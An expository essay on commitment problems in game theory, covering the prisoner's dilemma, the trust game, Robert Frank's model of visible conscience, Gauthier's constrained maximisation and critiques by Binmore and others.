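# Whether visibly ethical agents win cooperation that opportunists cannot

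## What a commitment problem is

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain by binding itself now to do something that it will later have reason not to do. A borrower who cannot convince lenders that he will repay has this problem, and so does a government that cannot convince a rival that it will keep to a treaty. The usual remedies are contracts, penalties and the prospect of further business. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank proposed another remedy, a conscience that other people can see. Partners will offer a visibly honest person deals that they would never offer an opportunist (someone who keeps his word only when it benefits him), and Frank argued that the honest person can therefore end up better off. He was writing about people, but the same question arises for firms and for AI systems that make deals on somebody's behalf.

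A case from *Thinking Strategically*, a chapter of an economics textbook from 2006, shows what is at stake. The owner of a thriving business wants to open an office in a distant city, where she will be unable to monitor the manager. She can pay him €1,000 a week, which is €500 more than he could earn elsewhere, and if he runs the office honestly she makes €1,000 a week herself. If he runs it dishonestly, he takes home €1,500 and she loses €500. (The loss would show up in her accounts, but a weak local market could produce the same loss, so the accounts alone would not convict him.)

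The candidate promises to be honest. Suppose the owner believes that all managers care only about income. She expects that once the office is open he will prefer the €1,500 he can get by stealing to the €1,000 he would earn honestly. She would then lose €500, whereas doing nothing loses her nothing, so she does not open the office. The candidate stays in his €500 job. Together they forgo €1,500 a week, a third of which would have been his. He would be better off if he could make himself unable to steal.

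### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study cooperation through a simpler and more symmetrical game, the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each goes free by confessing while the other stays silent, yet both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet. In general terms, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing what the other has chosen. Suppose that they meet only once and that the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

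| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

The four numbers have standard labels: T for the temptation to cheat a cooperator (6), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (4), P for the punishment of mutual defection (2) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, give the conditions that make such a game a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting must give a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so T > R and P > S, and mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, so R > P.

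With these payoffs, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. If both players defect, each gets 2, but each would have got 4 if both had cooperated.

Talking beforehand does not help if each player knows the other is an opportunist. A promise to cooperate does not change any of the four payoffs, so defecting is still worth 2 more when the moment comes. The promise also carries no information, because a player who intends to defect would make it too, since he gets 6 if his partner believes him and cooperates but only 2 if his partner defects. Even if the other player believed the promise, he would defect and take the 6, because he is an opportunist too. *Thinking Strategically* defines a credible promise as one that the promisor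 will have an interest in keeping when the time comes to act, and by that definition neither player here can make one.

A good character on one side is therefore not enough in this game. Someone who cooperated with everyone would get 0 from every opportunist. The principled agent in the debate about Frank's argument keeps its word and does not cheat a cooperative partner, even when it would gain by cheating and go unpunished, but it has no duty to cooperate with a partner who is about to cheat.

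### The trust game

In many bargains one side has to move first. The lender pays out before the borrower repays, and the owner opens the office before the manager decides whether to steal. In the trust game, which models this situation, the first mover, or trustor, decides whether to rely on the second, the trustee. If she does not, the game ends and each gets 2. If she does, he can honour her trust, which gives them 4 each, or abuse it, which gives him 6 and her 0. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, calls the game a one-sided prisoner's dilemma because only the trustee can cheat.

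Backward induction solves a game of this kind by starting from the last move and working back. An opportunistic trustee prefers 6 to 4, so he will abuse trust. The trustor foresees this and prefers 2 to 0, so she withholds trust. Akdeniz and van Veelen use a version with money, in which the trustor holds €3 and may send it to the trustee. The sum doubles on the way, and he chooses how much of the €6 to return. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so she sends nothing and finishes with €3, and he finishes with €0. If he could commit to returning €4, she would finish with €4 and he with €2.

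It is enough here for the trustee to be trustworthy, provided that the trustor knows it. Being an honest person can benefit him even though acting honestly lowers his payoff. Once the trustor has relied on him, honouring her trust lowers his payoff by 2, since he gets 4 when he could have had 6. But if she would rely only on a man she knows to be trustworthy, being that man raises his payoff from 2 to 4. Akdeniz and van Veelen make the same point about evolutionary fitness, which unselfish behaviour lowers but a commitment to unselfish behaviour can raise by changing how others act. An existing partner who would have held back may now go ahead. And where there is partner choice, the freedom to refuse a partner or pick another, a trustor with two candidates will take the committed one.

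### What can make a promise credible

An outside penalty can make a promise credible. In Raub's model, the trustee first hands over a hostage, something of value to him that he forfeits if he abuses trust. Honesty is then his better choice if the hostage is worth more to him than T − R, the extra he would get by cheating, which is 2 in the running example. In one of Raub's labour-market examples, an employee signs a contract to repay part of his training costs if he leaves early. In another, he buys a house near the office, which makes leaving expensive even without a contract. In the original dilemma of the two suspects, the penalty can come from the underworld's code of omertà, under which the organisation kills the family of anyone who informs.

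A record the agent wants to protect can have a similar effect. An agent who cheats gains 2 today but loses future business with the partner he cheated and anyone who hears about it. Whether that loss is large enough to deter him depends on how much future business there is and how well news of cheating spreads.

The remaining possibility is a disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way even when another act would earn more. *Thinking Strategically* returns to the distant office and supposes that the manager would pay €10,000 to avoid the guilt of embezzling. Stealing is now worth €1,500 − €10,000 = −€8,500 to him, against €1,000 for honesty. An owner who knows this will open the office, so the manager with a conscience ends up richer than the one without. Any guilt he would pay more than €500 to escape would be enough to keep him honest, which is the same threshold, T − R, that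 the hostage had to exceed.

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, sort these mechanisms by where the penalty for backing out comes from. Commitment is objective when the penalty comes from the outside world and subjective when it comes from within, mainly as painful emotion. They count reputation as external, whereas the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse had grouped concern for reputation with emotion. Their division is more useful for the present question, because a manager who is honest only to protect his reputation has no reason to be honest when it is not at risk.

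These mechanisms differ when detection is uncertain. If cheating is discovered with probability *q*, a penalty of *K* deters a trustee who weighs expected payoffs only when *q* × *K* is greater than T − R. With the running numbers, the penalty must exceed 2 if cheating is always discovered, 4 if it is discovered half the time, and 200 if it is discovered one time in a hundred. If it is never discovered, no penalty is large enough. Loss of reputation has the same limit, because it too harms the trustee only if somebody finds out. Guilt does not depend on *q*, because the trustee always knows what he did, so a disposition is the only one of these mechanisms that still works when nobody will ever discover the theft.

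Some everyday behaviour suggests that such dispositions exist. A diner far from home who will never see the waiter again loses nothing by leaving no tip. Yet *Thinking Strategically* cites research finding that tipping rates are essentially the same in restaurants with mostly out-of-town customers as in those with mostly local ones. This is evidence that people keep to a norm even when they have no reputation to protect, but not that the disposition benefits them, since the waiter serves the meal before learning who tips.

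Fessler and Quintelier argue that subjective commitments, such as dispositions, produce less reliable signals than objective ones. The owner of the business can read a contract or check that the manager has bought the house, but she has no comparable way to inspect his conscience.

### From Schelling to Frank

The modern study of commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His central observation was that having fewer options can be an advantage. In bargaining, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His best-known example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the promise is worthless because he will have no reason to keep it once he is free. This is a trust game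 with the kidnapper as trustor. Schelling's remedy was for the victim to secure his promise by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, by committing such an act in front of his captor.

Schelling was interested in threats at least as much as in promises, and a threat can work entirely at the other side's expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide €4 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who will accept any positive sum can expect €1 at most, while one who is known to reject anything below €2 gets €2. The commitment creates no new wealth and only moves €1 or more from the proposer to the responder, which is one reason Akdeniz and van Veelen warn that commitment need not serve the common good. Partner choice also works against this responder, since proposers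 would rather deal with someone who accepts less.

Theorists later extended the idea from burned bridges and blackmail to feelings. Akdeniz and van Veelen list a 1978 work by Schelling among the forerunners of the idea that moral sentiments let people commit themselves credibly to acts that would otherwise be irrational. In 1987 the economist Jack Hirshleifer summed up the idea in the title *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Anger can make a threat credible, much as guilt does for a promise. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person would want to have a conscience, and built a model in which tastes form according to how well they solve commitment problems. He used blushing as an illustration. A blush gives away a lie and embarrasses the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is an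 advantage when a bargain depends on trust.

Fessler and Quintelier object to calling an emotion a commitment "device", as Frank did, because the phrase implies that a person consists of a strategist and a second self whom the strategist manages. The objection is partly about words, but it is useful because nobody can decide to have a conscience when signing a contract. People who have one already got it from upbringing or evolution, so the argument has to be that people with a conscience do better on the whole than people without one.

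### What the dispute turns on

Whether they do better depends first on whether partners can see their disposition. If the owner cannot tell an honest candidate from the others, that candidate does not get the job, however strong his conscience. The disposition is harder to see in the cases where it is most needed. When theft is never discovered, honest and dishonest managers have the same clean record, so the owner must judge character from something other than how candidates behaved in similar jobs.

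An opportunist might also fake commitment. A mimic, an opportunist who displays the signs of a principled agent, gets every offer that the principled agent gets and then takes 6 where the principled agent takes 4. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that a mimic would have an advantage if the signs were noisy. They set this difficulty aside and argue that because people do reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them, some way of making commitment possible must have evolved. Such conduct is good evidence that the dispositions are real, but weaker evidence that visibility sustains them, since a trait can survive for other reasons.

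The trait that partners see may not have to be ethical. The owner of the distant office needs a manager who will not take the extra €500. Guilt would stop the manager, but so would personal devotion to the owner or an obsession with accurate books. Subjective commitment can also be harmful. One of Fessler and Quintelier's examples is a suicide bomber who acts out of outrage and wounded honour, and Akdeniz and van Veelen expect the mechanism that produces honesty to produce vengefulness as well. If partners care only about predictability, a visible conscience wins no more cooperation than any other visible trait that rules out cheating.

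## The case that visible honesty pays

In his 1987 paper, Frank modeled mathematically how a conscience can raise a person's income, and he expanded the argument in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In the preface, he credited Schelling, Hirshleifer and several others with the idea that an irrational disposition can be useful. But he thought they had not examined whether, or how, other people notice such a disposition.

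### What a conscience changes

In *Virtue is a grace*, Ridley (1996) retells one of Frank's examples, in which two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could overstate what he spent on food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If both are opportunists, each expects the other to cheat, and the restaurant never opens. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs used earlier fit it.

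A bookkeeper with no conscience compares 6 with 4 and cheats. Guilt changes the comparison, as it did for the manager of the distant office, and its timing matters as well as its size. The money from a false entry arrives today, while any damage to her reputation comes later, if at all. People often give too much weight to what is immediate, so even someone who would do better in the long run by being honest may cheat. Collins (2012) stresses this part of the theory in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt hurts at once, so it weighs against the immediate gain.

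Suppose the bookkeeper sympathizes with the cook and values each unit the cook receives at *w* units of her own. If the cook is honest, honesty is worth 4 + 4*w* to her and cheating is worth 6, so she is honest if *w* is greater than ½. With these payoffs, sympathy of that strength would also lead her to cooperate with a cook she knew was cheating, since 6*w* would exceed 2 + 2*w*. She therefore needs to be able to avoid such partners.

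Frank applied the same reasoning to anger. In the book's preface, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. To press charges, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. A purely calculating Jones would let the theft go, and Smith, knowing this, would take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't lose the $300 either. Frank concluded more generally that people who think only of their material interests often serve those interests badly.

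### Invisible and visible types

The 1987 model's population contains honest people, who are principled agents, and dishonest people, who are opportunists. 鵜野 (2021) explains the model step by step in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the paper. Agents can enter a full joint venture, which requires trust and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, or agree on a limited venture in which each can see everything the other does. Nobody can cheat in the limited venture, but each agent's payoff is only 2.

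Two opportunists in a full venture also get 2 each. It would be more realistic if they got less than people in limited ventures, which require no trust. Frank made the two payoffs equal because this is less favourable to the principled agents, who are most likely to fall back on the limited venture. If they can survive when the limited venture yields 2, they would also survive if it yielded more.

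Agents meet only once, so nobody can retaliate later. The type with the higher average payoff becomes more common. Frank had natural selection in mind. The economist David Friedman makes a parallel argument in *The Rational Bully* and points out that upbringing or self-training could have the same effect.

Suppose first that nobody can tell the types apart. Let *h* be the share of principled agents in the population, and let everyone enter full ventures with partners met at random. A principled agent gets 4 from another principled agent and 0 from an opportunist, so her average payoff is 4*h*. An opportunist gets 6 from a principled agent and 2 from another opportunist, so his average payoff is 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. He earns 2 more than she does at every value of *h*, so principled agents become rarer.

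The limited venture gives principled agents some protection. Once *h* is below ½, trusting others earns them 4*h*, which is less than 2, so they do better to trust nobody. Opportunists then have nobody to exploit, and both types earn 2. But principled agents never earn more than opportunists, so they cannot spread if nobody can see that they are principled.

The result reverses if everyone can identify the types at no cost. Principled agents accept only one another as partners and earn 4. Opportunists can deal only with each other and earn 2, so they become rarer in each generation and eventually die out.

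Real populations contain both types, and neither case can explain why. Frank proposed that people can learn something about each other's character, but only with effort and some error.

### When scrutiny has a cost

Suppose that a principled agent can pay 1 to identify a principled partner with certainty, whether by asking former colleagues, spending time with the candidate or watching closely during the negotiations. An agent who pays for this scrutiny earns 4 − 1 = 3, while one who takes whoever comes along earns 4*h* on average. Scrutiny is worth paying for when 3 is more than 4*h*, that is, when *h* is below 0.75.

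| Share of principled agents (*h*) | Principled, pays for scrutiny | Principled, takes any partner | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The opportunist's payoff jumps because principled agents change their behaviour when *h* reaches 0.75. Below that share, they all check their partners and keep opportunists out of their ventures. Opportunists then earn 2 while principled agents earn 3, so *h* rises. Above 0.75, cheats are so rare that principled agents earn more by not checking. They earn 4*h*, but an unchecked opportunist earns 2 + 4*h*, so *h* falls. The population therefore moves toward 0.75 from either side.

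When the share of principled agents is exactly 0.75, a principled agent earns 3 whether or not she checks, so suppose one in three does not check. An opportunist then has a 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25 chance of meeting a principled agent who trusts him without checking, which earns him 6. If all his other encounters earn him 2, his average is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. Checking, trusting without checking and opportunism then all earn 3, so none spreads at the expense of the others.

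Friedman describes the same balance in the job market. A dishonest employee gains what he steals, minus the trouble of stealing and hiding it. His employer loses what he steals and also pays for watching him. The employer's loss is normally larger than the thief's gain, so an employer who could recognise honest workers would offer them a wage premium greater than what they could gain by stealing. But if all workers were honest, no employer would bother to check, and a moderately good liar could collect the premium and steal as well. The number of liars therefore settles at the level where employers have just enough reason to keep checking.

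With a scrutiny cost of *C*, the break-even value of *h* satisfies 4*h* = 4 − *C*, so the share of opportunists is *C*/4. That share is 5 per cent at a cost of 0.2 and 25 per cent at a cost of 1. Once the cost reaches 2, a principled agent who checks gets no more than the 2 she could get from a limited venture, so she has no reason to check, and rare principled agents can no longer spread. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank's short teaching summary, concludes more generally that costlier detection means more cheats.

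### When the signs are unreliable

So far, agents who pay for scrutiny have always judged correctly. The 1987 paper has a more realistic version, in which even a careful observer can make mistakes. Each agent gives off a signal, a single number summarizing everything observable in face, voice and manner. Principled agents have higher signals on average, but chance also affects them, so some honest people look shifty and some cheats look sincere.

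鵜野 models the opportunists' signals as a bell curve centred on 2 and the principled agents' signals as one centred on 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of about 1 and stop two units from the centre, so opportunists' signals range from 0 to 4 and principled agents' signals from 1 to 5. A signal above 4 can come only from a principled agent, and one below 1 only from an opportunist. A signal between 1 and 4 could come from either, so an observer has to judge the odds.

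She does this with Bayes' rule, which combines what the signal suggests with how common each type is. Write *p*(*s*) for the height of the principled agents' curve at signal *s*, and *o*(*s*) for the height of the opportunists' curve. The probability that a partner with signal *s* is principled is

*h* × *p*(*s*) / [*h* × *p*(*s*) + (1 − *h*) × *o*(*s*)].

The same signal justifies more trust when more of the population is principled. Principled agents are about 1.8 times as likely as opportunists to give a signal of 3. A partner with that signal is honest with a probability of about 0.44 if 30 per cent of the population is principled, 0.65 if half is, and 0.81 if 70 per cent is.

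A principled agent then chooses between the full venture, which pays her 4 if her partner is honest and 0 if he is not, and the limited venture, which pays a certain 2. She should enter the full venture if the probability that he is honest is at least ½. She turns down the partner with a signal of 3 when 30 per cent of the population is principled, and accepts him when 70 per cent is. Her cut-off, the lowest signal she will accept, falls as principled agents become more common, from close to 4 when there are hardly any, to 2.5 when they make up half the population, to close to 1 when nearly everyone is principled.

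An agent cannot just choose the most honest-looking partner available, because everyone else wants that partner too. The two agents with the highest signals pair up, then the next two, and so on down to the cut-off, so partners have about the same signal. Agents below the cut-off settle for limited ventures. Looking honest therefore benefits opportunists as well, and a principled agent whose signal falls below the cut-off earns 2, the same as the cheats she resembles.

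The average payoffs follow from the two curves. The figures below use the payoffs of the running example and the densities that 鵜野 lists, rescaled so that each curve's total probability is 1.

| Share of principled agents (*h*) | Cut-off signal | Average for principled agents | Average for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.0 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 0.35 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
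| 0.57 | 2.25 | 2.88 | 3.01 |
| Near 1 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 5.56 |

When principled agents are very rare, only agents with signals above 4 are safe to deal with. These agents pair up and earn 4, the other principled agents earn 2, and no opportunist gets a deal with any of them. Principled agents therefore earn slightly more on average than opportunists, and their numbers grow, provided there is a small group to begin with, since a single one would have nobody to pair with. When nearly everyone is principled, almost any signal is good enough to get a deal, and most opportunists collect 6. In between, both averages rise with the principled share, *h*, but the opportunists' average rises faster and overtakes the principled average when *h* is slightly above one half. Principled agents become more common below that share and rarer above it, so the mixture is stable there.

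In the most complete version of the model, agents must also pay to observe these unreliable signals. 鵜野 uses a cost equivalent to 0.5 in the running example, which raises the required probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.625. The population settles with a share of principled agents between 0.48 and 0.63, which 鵜野 notes is higher than when signals are free to observe. The cost leads principled agents to set a stricter cut-off, which excludes more opportunists because their signals are lower on average.

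In the simpler model, by contrast, a higher cost meant more opportunists, because free scrutiny was also perfect and left no room for cheats. When signals are unreliable, free observation already lets many cheats in, and a cost that makes principled agents more selective can reduce the number of cheats. The simple calculation still gives the share of honest agents at which principled agents stop looking altogether (4*h* = 3.5, or *h* = 0.875), but the population settles well below that share. The figure of 75 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many people would be honest in a real society. In both versions, the population stays mixed because whichever type is rare does better than the common one.

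### Why the signs stay honest

The argument depends on a gap between the signal curves of principled agents and opportunists. If opportunists could look exactly like principled agents, a signal would carry no information, and the model would reduce to the case where types are invisible. Frank therefore had to explain why the gap persists.

An opportunist can promise anything, so Frank looked to bodily signs of emotion that people do not fully control, such as blushing, tone of voice, posture, breathing, sweating and movements of the eyes and face. Someone who blushes when he lies would usually prevent it if he could.

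Frank also argued that such signs began as side effects. When an emotion prepares the body to act, it changes muscle tension, breathing and blood flow, and onlookers can learn to interpret these changes even though they did not evolve as signals. This helps explain how visible honesty could have started. A sign that only advertised honesty would have been useless to the first person who had it, because nobody would have known what it meant.

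A determined liar can imitate some of the signs of honesty, but this takes effort because, as Friedman explains, he has to think as two people at once. He has to think as himself to work out when it is safe to steal, and as the honest person he is pretending to be so that his face and voice respond as hers would. An honest person only has to think as herself. Most people manage the double task badly, and Friedman concludes that for most of them the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest.

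In *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, the philosopher Vaios Koliofotis (2021) makes this part of the theory more precise by arguing that social emotions cause both the cooperative behaviour and the visible sign. A person who lost the guilt that keeps him honest would also stop blushing from guilt. If the behaviour and the sign had separate causes, a cheat could show the sign without cooperating. Koliofotis also points out that Frank's formal model does not establish that they share a cause. Frank included honest people with the honest sign and dishonest people with the dishonest one, but left out cheats with the honest sign, who would take over the population. The justification for leaving them out has to come from the psychology of emotion.

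Frank's model allows for some successful imitation, requiring only that principled agents look somewhat more honest than opportunists on average. He compared opportunists to the viceroy, a butterfly with wing markings like those of the poisonous monarch. Predators that have learned to avoid monarchs also leave viceroys alone, and the two species have long coexisted. Frank inferred that the copy must be imperfect, but that telling the two apart takes predators too much effort. (Biologists have since found that birds dislike the viceroy's taste too, which makes it a poor example.) People also make mistakes when detecting lies, even if they are trained experts.

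Collins, who admires the book, doubts that honesty is hard enough to fake. He points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy and seem to pretend with little effort. Perhaps they remain uncommon because people eventually find them out and stop dealing with them. In that case reputation would explain much of what Frank attributed to the face. The objection shows how much the model depends on the size of the gap between the curves, but does not refute it, since the model already includes opportunists with honest faces. The gap has to be measured, and in 1993 Frank and two colleagues tested how well people could predict who would cheat them.

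Spotting cheats more often than chance also does not guarantee principled agents an advantage. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher accept that people predict one another's choices better than chance. They argue that selfish people still earn more than people who cooperate only if others do, so evolution favours the selfish. Both observations can be true in Frank's model, as the table of average payoffs shows. At *h* = 0.57 the signals are as informative as at any other share, yet opportunists earn 3.01 and principled agents 2.88. If selfish people earn more today, principled agents are becoming rarer. To conclude that they will disappear, one would also have to show that the selfish keep their lead as principled agents become scarce.

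### How much the argument claims

The model shows that some principled agents can survive in competition with opportunists, but not that honesty always wins or that honest people end up richer than cheats. In a stable mixture the two types earn the same on average, since otherwise the type that earned more would still be growing. With a perfect check that costs 1, everybody in the mixed population earns 3, compared with 2 if all were opportunists and 4 if all were principled and nobody had to check.

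Equal earnings are enough for Frank's purpose. He wrote that self-interest is an important human motive and claimed only that material pressures leave room for nobler ones. Frank (2005) later turned this into a rule for economists in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, writing that a theorist may add other tastes to self-interest only after showing that they plausibly do not hamper people in the competition for resources. A visible conscience can pass this test, but one that nobody could see would fail because its owner would lose to opportunists whenever she trusted anyone.

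The argument also does not imply that every honest act benefits the person who does it. The diner who tips far from home gets nothing in return, and Ridley describes such losses as part of having moral sentiments. She cannot switch off her conscience when it is useless to her, and if she could, it would give her partners no assurance. Ridley also raises a cynic's reply, that if trustworthiness brings a return, then generosity is only an investment in it. This may be a fair description of why the sentiment evolved, but it does not describe the diner's motive when she tips. If she were calculating the return, she would be an opportunist with a long time horizon.

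The gains also depend on being able to choose partners. In the model, a principled agent can always turn a partner down and take the limited venture instead. Friedman contrasts this with a centrally planned economy, where a distant official assigns each worker a job and salary. An honest worker gets no premium over a dishonest one in the same job, who can also steal. Friedman expects fewer honest people in such a society, even if honesty is easy to see.

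Nobody in the model chooses whether to have a conscience. Agents are honest or dishonest from the start, and only the proportions change. 鵜野 ends by noting that real people have both honest and dishonest impulses. Such a person might wonder whether he should strengthen the honest ones. In the model, honest people can compete with dishonest ones, but that gives him no reason to keep his word once a partner has trusted him and he could take 6 instead of 4.

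## The case that a rational agent would choose to be principled

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply the reason missing from Frank's model. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that someone who cares only about her own aims would choose to be a person who keeps fair agreements, and that she acts rationally each time she keeps one, even when she could do better by breaking it. Gauthier wanted to show that cheats reason badly, while Frank needed to show only that honest people can hold their own against them.

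The problem goes back to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which a sceptic called the Foole accepts that agreements can be useful but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him. Philosophers commonly treat Hobbes's state of nature, in which there is no government, as a prisoner's dilemma, and Mintoff's *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* uses it to illustrate the problem. Each person does better by keeping the right to use force, whatever the other person does. But if both keep it, the resulting balance of terror is worse for both than the calmer peace they would have if both gave it up. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who punishes people for breaking agreements, but Gauthier wanted a solution that would work without punishment.

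### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

An opportunist is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, someone who always chooses the act that best serves her aims, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser considers what she and her partner could achieve together. If the joint outcome is fair and better for her than if nobody cooperated, and she expects her partner to do his part, she does hers and gives up the extra she could get by cheating. If she expects him to cheat, she defects too.

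A constrained maximiser is a principled agent, but she doesn't need sympathy or guilt, because her constraint is a policy for pursuing her own aims. Suppose two people know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. A straightforward maximiser may cooperate in the early rounds to encourage her partner to do the same, but she defects in the tenth because there are no later rounds to influence. A constrained maximiser cooperates in the tenth round as well if she expects her partner to.

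Gauthier asked which of these dispositions a rational person would choose. A simple argument favours straightforward maximisation. Defecting is the dominant strategy, so whatever the partner does, a straightforward maximiser never does worse than a constrained one and sometimes does better.

Gauthier replied that this argument treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, when it may depend on the disposition the partner sees in the agent. Suppose people are transparent, meaning that everyone knows everyone else's disposition for certain. Constrained maximisers then cooperate only with each other and do better than opportunists, as principled agents do in Frank's model when everyone can identify them at no cost.

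Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects that this second argument is also flawed. The argument certainly depends on who else is in the population. If some people cooperate with everyone, a straightforward maximiser takes 6 from them and a constrained maximiser takes only 4. This is why the philosopher Peter Danielson later proposed "reciprocal cooperators" that exploit such people as well.

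### How well agents must read each other

Gauthier assumed that real people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. A constrained maximiser will therefore sometimes miss a chance to cooperate and sometimes mistakenly cooperate with a cheat. Whether constraint still benefits her depends on how often each mistake happens.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and suppose people meet at random. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. When nobody cooperates, each player gets P.

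A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. They recognise each other with probability *p*, and she then gains R − P. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*. He exploits her with probability *q*, and she then loses P − S. Her average payoff is

P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S).

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he exploits somebody. He meets a constrained maximiser with probability *r* and exploits her with probability *q*, which earns him an extra T − P. His average payoff is

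P + *rq*(T − P).

Constraint pays when the first average is greater than the second. Subtracting P from both and dividing by *rq*(R − P) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)(P − S) / [*r*(R − P)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting cheats and grows as they become more common. With the payoffs of the running example, the first term is 4/2 = 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so *p*/*q* must exceed 1 + 1/*r*.

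| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* = 0.8, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| Near 1 | 2 | 0.40 |

When half the population is constrained, two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p* = 0.8, and a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one with probability *q* = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 2.6 and straightforward ones 2.4. If *q* rises to 0.3, the averages become 2.5 and 2.6, and constraint is no longer the better choice. Reading people better than chance is therefore not enough to make constraint rational. Even in a population with hardly any straightforward maximisers, constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are exploited when they meet a straightforward one, and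 only experiments can show whether people are that accurate.

The condition becomes easier to meet as constrained maximisers become more common, whereas in Frank's model principled agents had the advantage when they were rare. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better only when *r* is above ½. If people copied whichever type was doing better, a population that started above that point would become entirely constrained, and one that started below it entirely straightforward. Frank's population settles at a mixture because his principled agents become less cautious as cheats become rarer, while in Gauthier's formula *p* and *q* stay the same whatever the share of cheats.

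Gauthier also simplified the case where two constrained maximisers fail to recognise each other by giving both of them P, as if both had defected. But one might trust the other without being trusted in return, and then she gets S and her partner gets T by mistake. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model and examines what values the recognition probabilities can take.

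In the running example, the simplification makes constraint look slightly worse than it is. Suppose that each constrained maximiser judges her partner independently, trusting a constrained partner with probability *a* and a straightforward one with probability *b*. Counting every combination of judgements, constraint is the better choice if *a*/*b* exceeds 1 + 1/*r*. This has the same form as the old condition, except that *a* is the chance that one agent judges correctly, whereas *p* is the chance that both do, which is *a*². If *a* is 0.8 and half the population is constrained, constraint is better in Gauthier's version only if cheats succeed less than 21 per cent of the time, and in the fuller version only if they succeed less than 27 per cent of the time. The versions differ in this direction because a one-sided mistake gives the pair 6 in total, while mutual defection gives them only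 4. In a game where victims lose much more than cheats gain, the simplification would make constraint look better than it is.

Franssen's main objection is that the argument suits a single rational person who joins a population that simply follows rules. For that person, *r* is fixed. But if everyone is choosing a disposition rationally, *r* depends on what they all choose. When everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, *r* is zero, no value of *p*/*q* is high enough, and nobody gains by being the first to change. Rational people could therefore remain opportunists, even if all of them would be better off constrained.

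### Whether the game leaves room for a disposition

The economist Ken Binmore thinks the argument goes wrong before any of these calculations. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accuses both Gauthier and Frank of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He notes that Darwin had already considered and rejected the idea that people's involuntary expressions reliably signal how they will behave, and adds that any newspaper is full of reports of successful deceit.

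The newspapers are good evidence against transparency but weaker evidence against translucency, since Gauthier's condition allows some successful deceit. Binmore's formal objection, which he made at length in *Playing Fair* (1994), is harder to answer. The description of a game includes everything the players can do and everything they know when they act. The prisoner's dilemma, as described, does not let a player first choose a disposition, show it to the other player and then stay bound by it.

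A game theorist can add a stage to the dilemma in which each player first chooses to be constrained or straightforward. Each then sees the other's choice, and neither can change. If both choose constraint, they get 4 each, and otherwise they get 2 each. Choosing constraint can never hurt a player and may help, so a rational player has good reason to choose it. But this is a different game, because cooperation depends on the players' added ability to see each other's choices and bind themselves to their own. If either player can reconsider before the final move, the original dilemma returns.

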